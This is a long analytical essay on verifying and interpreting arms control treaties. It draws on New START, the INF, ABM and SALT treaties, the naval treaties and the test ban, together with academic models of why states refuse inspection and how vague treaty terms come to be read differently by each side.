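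|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% | 45% |
| 20 | 40% | 79% |
| 40 | 65% | 96% |
| 80 | 89% | Over 99% |

These figures are illustrative and somewhat overstate the chance of detection, since the ten inspections also had to cover bombers, and inspectors could not reach missiles on submarines at sea. They suggest that a state that cheated would do better to put its extra warheads on a few missiles. Spreading 40 extra warheads over 40 missiles would carry a 65 percent risk of discovery within a year, compared with 18 percent for putting five on each of eight missiles. Either way, the state would exceed the ceiling of 1,550 by less than three percent, a very small gain for the risk of losing the treaty.

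Inspections were best at keeping false alarms rare. Inspectors are unlikely to miscount a handful of covered objects, and the host is there to correct them if they do. In the repeated game, avoiding false alarms mattered at least as much as catching cheats.

### The limits since February 2026

Both countries announced that they had met the ceilings by the deadline of 5 February 2018. Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in February 2023, and without inspections, American officials had to estimate numbers that they had once been able to check. In their compliance report for 2024, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes, they could say only that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit" of 1,550 "by a small number" during parts of the year.

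In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limit on either country's deployed strategic weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). That day, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" to replace it (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

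Accounts differ on what replaced the limits. Two days after the expiry, the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, described the two countries as having no treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks. If the handshake deal existed, its six months ran out in early August. While it lasted, it would have replaced a countable limit with a promise to do nothing "drastic", a word each government would have had to interpret for itself.

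There was no sign of a successor by then. On 5 August, a source told Kommersant in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries had no dialogue on the matter and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. Washington wants any new agreement to include China, while Moscow wants talks to take account of British and French weapons. The Kremlin's spokesman repeated Moscow's position on 20 October, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, which relayed a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

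The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Their agreement, like Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gives no quantity to check by satellite or inspection.

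### An exact range and a disputed missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was simpler than New START in one respect, because its limit was zero. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and even one such missile was a violation. The drafters defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before its fuel ran out, so a state could not escape the ban by promising to fly a long-range missile only a short way.

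In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometers. American officials replied that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. They said Russia had tested the missile to well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

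The INF Treaty narrowed the argument by specifying a range. Russia had to answer with a range too, and the one it gave was 20 kilometers below the banned range. If the treaty had banned "missiles that threaten Europe", Russia could have replied that its missile was defensive, and the two sides might have argued for years about what counts as a threat. Other governments could see exactly what was in dispute, and in December 2018 the members of NATO endorsed the American accusation.

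The 500-kilometer limit did not stop Russia from building the missile, and it gave no way to determine how far the missile could fly. The evidence came from American intelligence, which officials were reluctant to publish in full. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains that both sides had wanted to phase them out because long-term observation could expose other weapons and installations. Inspectors might not have settled the matter anyway. A New START inspector could count re-entry vehicles on the spot, but a missile's range depends on its fuel and engine, and an outsider has to infer it from flight tests or from a close examination that the missile's owner is unlikely to permit.

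### Effort moves to what nobody counts

A state could get around the hypothetical limit on bombers by buying drones, and navies found similar substitutes after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships, chiefly battleships, as well as the size of each ship and the caliber of its guns. Aside from aircraft carriers, which had their own limits, a warship counted as a capital ship only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than eight inches. States could build as many ships within both thresholds as they liked. Within a few years, the main navies were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, the most powerful ships that did not count as capital ships.

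Britain, the United States and Japan closed this gap in 1930 with the London Naval Treaty, which limited cruisers as well and gave a separate allowance to those with guns above 6.1 inches. Naval architects designed ships up to each new limit. Japan, for example, built four Mogami-class cruisers, each with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and replaced those guns with eight-inch ones before the Second World War.

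*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that the naval treaties did suppress competition in large warships until the mid-1930s and that governments spent less on such ships, even as other arming continued. Admirals had preferred battleships when they were free to choose, so cruisers were a second choice for the navies that built them instead.

The thing an agreement counts can also be a poor measure of what it is meant to limit. The interim agreement that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and the categories were clear enough, except for "heavy" missiles, which were left undefined. But a launcher counted the same whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. The United States eventually put the Minuteman III, which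 carried three separately targeted warheads, in 550 silos that had held or could have held single-warhead missiles. This added 1,100 warheads without adding launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in the mid-1970s.

The first Minuteman III missiles were in their silos by 1970, so SALT I did not cause the move to multiple warheads. But once it fixed the number of launchers, each side could still expand its arsenal by putting more warheads on each missile. Multiple warheads also made a crisis more dangerous. When each missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for every silo it destroys. With three warheads on each missile, it may destroy several silos for each missile it fires, so both sides have more reason to shoot first.

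Later negotiators changed what they counted. In START I, signed in 1991, they assigned each type of missile a warhead count, so that counting launchers gave a maximum number of warheads. In New START they counted the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, which required access far more intrusive than satellite photography. Counting warheads more directly left less room to substitute uncounted weapons for counted ones, but each side had to show the other more of its forces.

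New START did not cover every delivery system, and Russian officials argued that some of their new strategic weapons fell outside its definitions, according to the Congressional Research Service. One such weapon is the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The Avangard, a glide vehicle that travels on an ordinary long-range missile, did fall under the definitions, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in November 2019. Both weapons could destroy a city, but whether they counted under the treaty depended on how they travelled there.

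The drafters had foreseen the problem, and Article V gave each party the right to raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the treaty's joint commission, but not the right to have it counted. In March 2019, Russia's ambassador said that his country had no interest in expanding the treaty to cover its new systems, and that if it ever did so, it would insist on discussing American missile defenses and long-range conventional weapons.

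### Why an honest state may refuse inspection

States could count silos by satellite, but to count warheads they had to let foreign inspectors onto their missile bases. Coe and Vaynman argue that this access is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who can see that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. The state may therefore refuse inspection even if it has nothing illegal to hide, and its rival will then refuse the deal because it cannot check compliance.

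Their model has two states. One may arm in secret, and the other may respond with an arms race or a war. In each period, the second state offers a division of whatever they are disputing, and the first decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm. Arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone knows at once. If the attempt fails, the rival still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the state is open to monitoring. As before, δ discounts future payoffs. A deal without inspections is possible if

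δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

A deal can last only if the threat of losing the surplus, on the left, outweighs the temptation to cheat, on the right. S is the surplus that the two states share by avoiding an arms race or war, and the term in brackets is the probability that an attempt to arm becomes known, either because it succeeds or because the rival detects it. W is what a newly armed state can expect from a conflict and V is what it gets if the deal collapses, so a state that tries to arm pays *k* and gains W − V with probability λ.

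If τ is too low, the state can raise it by admitting inspectors. In the repeated game, detection had no downside, so a higher rate was always better. Coe and Vaynman add an upper limit, because as openness increases, the inspecting side learns more that would help it in a war, and at some point it would rather use that knowledge than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is below the most the inspected state can safely allow.

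The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, no matter how tempting cheating was or how slowly the other side would respond. The state would open itself to inspection until it no longer gained from cheating. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain the absence of arms control, and transparency must also have some drawback that limits how much of it states will accept.

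Coe and Vaynman tested the argument against evidence of what policymakers believed in three cases: Iraq's weapons programs from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In each case, they asked whether intelligence alone could verify a limit and, if not, whether the necessary inspections looked dangerous.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction was at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the security office that both guarded him and concealed weapons programs. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In repeated-game terms, this was a false alarm, because an innocent government with something else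 to protect behaved much like a guilty one.

Between the wars, governments could verify limits on battleships without inspections. The ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt" about their number or the size of their guns. The treaty's tonnage limits were more exact than anyone could check, since spies could not detect small excesses. But the Admiralty considered these unimportant, and a violation large enough to be dangerous would be noticed. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from civil to military aircraft and conscripts could quickly return to service. Britain refused inspection partly because it would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

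The INF negotiations are the strongest case, because the weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, the Americans suggested access to a single production plant, where a sensor could identify a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew this would miss some violations. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it, and the two sides reached agreement. New START applied the same idea by allowing covers over re-entry vehicles, so that inspectors could count them but see little else.

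The argument is less certain to hold beyond these cases. Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differ widely rather than sampling from all failed negotiations. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but this does not mean that fear of inspection caused that share. A government that wants to keep its weapons for other reasons can also cite the danger of spies, which sounds better than admitting that it prefers to arm. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. This reply is persuasive for a government that acts as one body, but less so where the armed forces or an arms industry benefit from the spending.

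### Which technologies negotiators can count

Whether inspections are necessary, and how much they reveal, depends partly on the weapon. Vaynman and Volpe separate two properties that people usually combine under the label "dual use". Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Outsiders need closer access to detect a breach when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon will also see a great deal else.

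The researchers listed 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in the modern era, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some technologies changed over time, so the list yielded 29 episodes. The researchers rated each episode high or low on both properties and compared the ratings with the agreements that states had reached or failed to reach.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
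|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. |
| **Widespread use** | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with intelligence or restricted inspections as the check. | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. Almost no agreements. |

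The paper's main finding concerns the "dead zone" at the bottom right of the table. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1979, but they tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have shown what a spacecraft was for, but by then satellites also supported conventional forces and much of the economy, and the Reagan administration judged that inspection would reveal too much.

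Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States accepted nuclear inspectors because reactors and enrichment plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear power, but they did not mention any wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

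Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I to better satellites, which made inspections unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe emphasize that military missiles had become easy to distinguish from space rockets. American intelligence reported in 1962 that the Soviet space program and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, while military missiles sat in underground silos. The two explanations are compatible, since satellites can help verify a limit on missiles only if they can detect the launchers and the launchers look different from those for space rockets. But they suggest different remedies when a limit is hard to verify. Governments can invest in better sensors, or they can agree to build and base their weapons in recognizable ways, as New START does by requiring nuclear-equipped bombers to look different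 from conventional ones of the same type.

The dead zone is a plausible pattern, but it rests on five episodes, and the researchers who rated the technologies knew how the negotiations had ended. One of the five produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe still count in favor of their theory because it has major verification problems. That is reasonable for explaining which limits states can verify, but less helpful for explaining which limits they will sign, since governments evidently sign some they cannot check. Vaynman and Volpe also expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, a forecast that depends on how inspectors could examine such systems.

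When a weapon's production is hard to observe, a treaty can limit its use instead of its possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is far easier to see than their production. The disadvantage is that a rival can respond only after the damage has happened. A state could stockpile gas and still comply with the protocol until it used the gas in war.

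## How vague terms come to be read differently by each side

If negotiators cannot find something to count, or cannot agree on what to count, they may still sign a treaty and leave the question open. Each government then has to answer it alone, because its armed forces need to know what they are allowed to build.

A hypothetical treaty allows each side "a small number of bombers", and one country's air force already plans to have 90. Its defense ministry will probably ask its lawyers whether the treaty allows 90, rather than what "a small number" means in general. The lawyers can make a respectable case that 90 is a small number because the country once had 600. On their advice, the ministry builds hangars, trains crews and signs contracts. Ten years later, adopting a stricter reading would mean scrapping aircraft and admitting a violation. The other country had planned for 40 bombers and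 decided early on that "a small number" means about 40. Its officials see cheating and regard the legal argument as an excuse, although the lawyers may have been sincere.

When each state interprets a treaty for itself and no court can choose a number, both readings can last as long as the treaty does. Governments have had similar disputes over political texts such as the Helsinki Final Act, and they already describe some commitments on AI differently. Binding treaties are better for studying the problem because international law has rules for interpreting them.

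### The rules for interpreting a treaty

The rules for interpreting treaties are in Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. More than 100 states attended the conference that adopted it, and none voted against these articles, according to the European Patent Office (1984). The rules are also customary law, so they apply to the United States, which never ratified the convention.

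Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. A document that only one party wrote counts as context only if the others accepted it as related to the treaty. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and their later practice if it establishes such an agreement. Article 32 lets the interpreter use the negotiating record to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning if it is still ambiguous, obscure or absurd.

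These rules list what a government should consider but give little help when the considerations conflict. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), a set of conclusions drafted by UN legal experts, describes interpretation as "a single combined operation". A lawyer who favors 90 bombers can stress the ordinary meaning of "small", while an opponent can stress the treaty's purpose of reducing the threat of air attack.

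Later practice helps least when rivals disagree about what a term means. Under the 2018 conclusions, practice counts as an authentic guide to meaning only if it reflects a common understanding that the parties know of and accept. If one party has acted on its own reading for years, that conduct is only a supplementary aid. But silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction, so a government that dislikes its rival's conduct has a legal reason to protest early, even when it would prefer to wait for better evidence.

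Article 33 covers treaties with more than one official language. The versions are equally authoritative unless the parties agree otherwise, and interpreters must presume that the terms mean the same in all of them. If a difference remains after they have applied the other rules, they must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions. *Article 33. Interpretation of treaties authenticated in two or more languages*, a legal commentary, notes that such differences may emerge only some time after a treaty is concluded. For example, the English text of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses forbids the parties to "develop" certain systems, while the Russian text forbids them to "create" (*sozdavat'*) them. An engineer might say that development starts with a design and creation ends with a working device. The United States and the Soviet Union could have settled on a point between the two only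 if one had accepted the other's view of what reconciled the texts.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territories against missiles. Each feared that a rival with such a defense might attack, expecting to survive retaliation. Both needed early-warning radars to detect an attack, but a large radar deep inside a country could also help guide interceptors. Article VI(b) therefore barred each side from deploying early-warning radars in future "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward".

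In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from the time, it was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed northeast. It faced some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. American officials could establish from a photograph and a map alone that its location and direction were wrong for an early-warning radar.

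Soviet officials said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, rather than claiming that it was on the periphery. The two delegations had initialed a set of agreed statements with the treaty, reproduced in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). One of them limited the power of large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, but exempted those that track objects in outer space. Moscow's defense relied on this exemption, which depended on a radar's purpose. A satellite can photograph where a radar stands and which way it faces, but not what its owner intends to use it for.

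Soviet officials knew that their defense of the radar was weak. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon retells the account of two Soviet arms control experts, Savel'yev and Detinov. They said that the defense minister and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper than a permitted site such as Norilsk, in the far north, where builders would have faced brutal weather and had no infrastructure, and that space tracking was the cover story. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward (Katayev 1986).

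The Soviet leadership looked for something in exchange. Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues (1987) set out the options in *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a memorandum signed by six senior officials, including the foreign minister. As a last resort, they would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. They also countered that the United States had put a new large radar into service at Thule in Greenland and begun another at Fylingdales in England, both outside its own territory.

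Washington replied that these were modernized versions of radars it already had there. The treaty was much less clear on this point. Article VI(b) applied to radars deployed "in the future", and the State Department (1972) had explained to President Nixon that existing early-warning radars would not be affected. But the drafters had not said whether a far more capable radar on an old site counted as existing or new. The treaty's modernization clause did not settle this, since it covered only missile defense systems and their components.

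In August 1988 a review of the ABM treaty ended in disagreement over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be impossible until the radar was gone (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). It also considered calling the radar a "material breach" of the treaty, which would have given it legal grounds to end it. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to dismantle the radar unconditionally. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). Workers had started taking it down by May 1990 (Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

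The exact rule had not stopped the Soviet military from building the radar, and Moscow took six years to concede the violation. But the rule left Soviet officials few ways to defend the radar. Even American supporters of arms control, including Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of the ABM Treaty, rejected the cover story, though they had good reason to play down the charge.

### "Other physical principles"

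The drafters also had to deal with weapons that nobody had yet built. Article II defines an ABM system as one designed to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under Article V, the parties may not develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Agreed Statement D covers systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, that could replace the three listed components. If either side created such systems, the parties would discuss specific limits and adopt them by amending the treaty.

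Suppose one side wanted to test a laser weapon in orbit. On the narrow reading, the word "currently" in the treaty's definition of an ABM system means that the three components listed there are examples. A laser that shoots down missiles is then an ABM system, and Article V bans testing it in space. On the broad reading, the articles cover only the three listed components, and lasers fall under Agreed Statement D alone. Some advocates of the broad reading went further and argued that the treaty would permit deployment.

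| | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Broadest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a laser weapon at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a laser weapon in space | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser weapon | Banned unless the parties agree | Banned unless the parties agree | Allowed |

For 13 years the difference had little practical importance. But in 1983 President Reagan began the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which included work on space-based defenses. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad reading on television in October 1985. In the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (McFarlane 1985), he told Reagan that the interpretation had come to light while officials were examining what SDI research the treaty allowed, a question similar to the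 one the lawyers in the bomber example started from.

The broad reading had a serious textual argument behind it. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper defending that reading, argued that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future systems. Interpreters generally try to avoid readings that make part of a text redundant.

Agreed Statement D begins by giving its purpose, which is to ensure that the parties fulfill their obligation not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III allows. That makes sense only if the obligation already covers future systems. The State Department also explained in a 1972 letter that Article II defines a system by its function. The narrow reading therefore seems better, but the letter's passage on future systems mentions only deployment, which the ordinary broad reading also forbids, and does not explicitly rule out testing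 a laser in orbit.

Each side found support in the Vienna Convention's other aids to interpretation. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the text and the negotiating record fully justified the broad reading. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, concluded the opposite, largely from what officials had told the Senate before ratification. Sofaer conceded that some of Nixon's officials had implied at the time that the narrow reading was correct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, both countries had kept to the narrow reading for 15 years. This was not conclusive, because a government that has no laser to test will keep to the narrow reading whatever it thinks the treaty means. The 2018 conclusions require practice that shows the parties have taken a position on the meaning.

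An experiment called Delta 181 shows how far officials could stretch the ABM Treaty's wording. They had considered using an interceptor launched from orbit to intercept a target in space, and a document published by the State Department sets out the judgments needed to justify this. They had to call the weapon an "ABM interceptor missile", because Article VI barred giving any other missile the ability to stop strategic missiles. But Article II listed interceptor missiles, so Article V appeared to ban testing one from space. The Defense Department answered that the weapon used "other physical principles", since it found its target by infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar. This argument would treat the same weapon as a listed component under one article and a new kind of system under another.

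Reagan did not order such a test. In *NSDD 192*, a secret directive of October 1985, he called a broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept SDI within its existing plans, which officials had designed to fit the narrow reading. The Soviet Union had said that acting on the broad reading would violate the treaty, several NATO allies had objected, and Gerard Smith had complained that it would gut the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*). The dispute still did damage at Reykjavik in October 1986, where Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed over how far the United States could test SDI outside the laboratory.

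Keeping to the narrow reading hampered the research more as it advanced. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record that in 1987 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complained that the Delta 181 experiment had been meant to intercept its target but "is now redesigned to miss". The narrow reading had evidently changed at least one experiment, even though the president thought that reading was wrong. Congress also used its control of the budget to hold the program to it.

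Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, and John Rhinelander had both worked on the 1972 treaty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, they agreed in 1987 that the real issue was what counted as a component, not whether to read the treaty broadly or narrowly. Nitze described a proposal from the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov to set a threshold for each type of laser, above which it would count as a component. The treaty already set such a threshold for radars, with a limit of three million on the product of power in watts and antenna area in square meters.

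Gorbachev suggested in April 1987 that experts from both countries agree on a list of devices to keep out of space. A joint working group on what the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted had existed since January but had made no progress, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the American government remained officially committed to the broad reading. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. The two countries never agreed on whether the treaty allowed a laser test in orbit.

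### A missile that only Washington defined

In the ABM talks, American negotiators sometimes clarified what a term covered by raising it with the Soviet delegation. In May 1971 they said that the ban on mobile systems should rule out all launchers and radars that were not permanent fixed types. Eleven months later the Soviet delegation replied that there was "a general common understanding on this matter". However, the Americans had to record their explanation of "tested in an ABM mode" as a unilateral statement.

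SALT I's interim agreement barred the United States and the Soviet Union from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The United States worried about heavy missiles because they could carry many warheads, and only the Soviet Union was building modern ones. The Soviet delegation refused to agree on a definition. On the day of signing, the Americans declared that they would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service.

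Under the Vienna rules, such a declaration is part of the treaty's context only if the other party accepts it, and the Soviet Union never did. In the mid-1970s it began replacing its light SS-11 missiles with the considerably larger SS-19, which could carry six warheads. Critics in the United States called this a violation. They had a good case under the American definition, but the Soviet Union had kept the promise as it interpreted it, and the American government could not identify an agreed term that the Soviets had broken.

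The two countries finally defined a heavy missile in SALT II, which they signed in 1979. A missile was heavy if its launch weight, or the weight it could deliver, exceeded that of the heaviest light missile already deployed, the Soviet SS-19. The Soviet deployment had therefore largely determined the limit before negotiators set it.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but its negotiators did not define an explosion. The missing definition matters because weapons laboratories carry out experiments that resemble tests to different degrees. In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A supercritical experiment does start one, though scientists can keep the energy it releases (the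 yield) very small.

The United States reads the nuclear test ban treaty as a "zero yield" ban, which permits subcritical experiments and forbids supercritical ones. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggested in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that Russia and China may think the treaty allows small chain reactions. Neither government has publicly said that it does. If they do read the treaty that way, American analysts would see a violation in an experiment that Russian or Chinese scientists regard as routine maintenance.

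American accusations have grown more specific. For years, US compliance reports have assessed that Russia conducted supercritical tests. In late 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were testing and called for the United States to resume tests "on an equal basis". His energy secretary said soon afterwards that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, accused China of conducting a yield-producing nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" and said that the United States was inventing excuses to resume its own tests.

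The head of the test-ban organization said its monitoring network had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test on that date, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. But the network can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly three percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (Hansler and Atwood 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). DiNanno said China had also used decoupling, which is setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. The United States has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect such tests (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

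A better definition would help with only some of these disputes. An explosion of several hundred tons would be hard to defend under any plausible reading, and China denies that one took place rather than arguing that it was legal, so that dispute is about evidence. The missing definition matters more to the charge against Russia, since a supercritical experiment with a tiny yield might be lawful on one reading and unlawful on the other. An agreed ban on every chain reaction would settle that legal question, but the experiments would be just as hard to detect.

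The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not do anything that would defeat its "object and purpose" until the state makes clear that it will not join. Each government also judges for itself whether one very small test would do that. Kommersant reported in September 2026 that a 179th state had recently ratified, and that Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force. The moratorium on testing that the largest nuclear powers have kept since the 1990s is now in doubt.

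### Whether interests explain the disputes

A skeptic could say the wording hardly mattered in any of these cases. The Soviet military wanted a cheaper radar, the Reagan administration wanted to test weapons in space, and their lawyers found whatever arguments they could. With different wording, the governments would have quarreled over some other phrase.

Reagan told reporters that the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty could interfere with SDI as the program progressed, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The 1987 paper that defended the broad reading as legally correct also called it "vital to deploying SDI". The two countries later swapped arguments. In 2000 Russia complained that an American radar at Vardø in Norway violated the treaty, and American and Norwegian officials answered that it tracked debris in space (The Moscow Times'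 *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty*). Their claim may well have been true, but Washington had refused to accept the same kind of defense for the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

Interests also help explain why Moscow gave way. Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling the radar would open the way to one. He added that it would strengthen the Soviet Union's position in demanding an answer about the radars in Greenland and England. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that the admission also removed an American argument for SDI. Without such incentives, Moscow might have gone on violating even an exact rule.

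The wording may have affected what officials believed in private and who supported them, as well as the arguments they could make. In the Soviet case, Katayev admitted the violation in an internal note while diplomats were still denying it. In the American case, officials came to call the broad reading the "legally correct interpretation" even in secret meetings. Such papers are an imperfect guide to belief, since officials also write them to win arguments with colleagues. Still, officials evidently found it much easier to believe a convenient reading of "other physical principles" than to believe that Krasnoyarsk was on the Soviet border.

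The two disputes involved the same treaty, parties and decade, but the stakes differed. The Soviet Union gave up one unfinished radar, while the United States would have had to give up part of a program on which it planned to spend $26 billion in five years. The Soviet Union also had a new leader who wanted better relations, and it may have needed a deal more.

The radars at Thule and Fylingdales are a closer comparison because the same article applied to them and the issue was again a few large installations. The Americans could rely on a gap in the text about replacing old radars. They never conceded a violation, and both radars stayed. This fits the view that wording matters, but also the view that the stronger party got its way.

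Nitze's advice from October 1985 suggests that both wording and interests shaped how Washington read the treaty. In a memorandum published by the State Department, he argued that the traditional reading allowed all the research then planned. He wanted to preserve the basis for calling Krasnoyarsk an "evident violation", and to keep in reserve a looser reading of the provisions on new technologies in case Moscow did not comply. He could recommend both because the provision covering Krasnoyarsk was clear enough to support an accusation, while those on new technologies were vague enough to leave room for a response.

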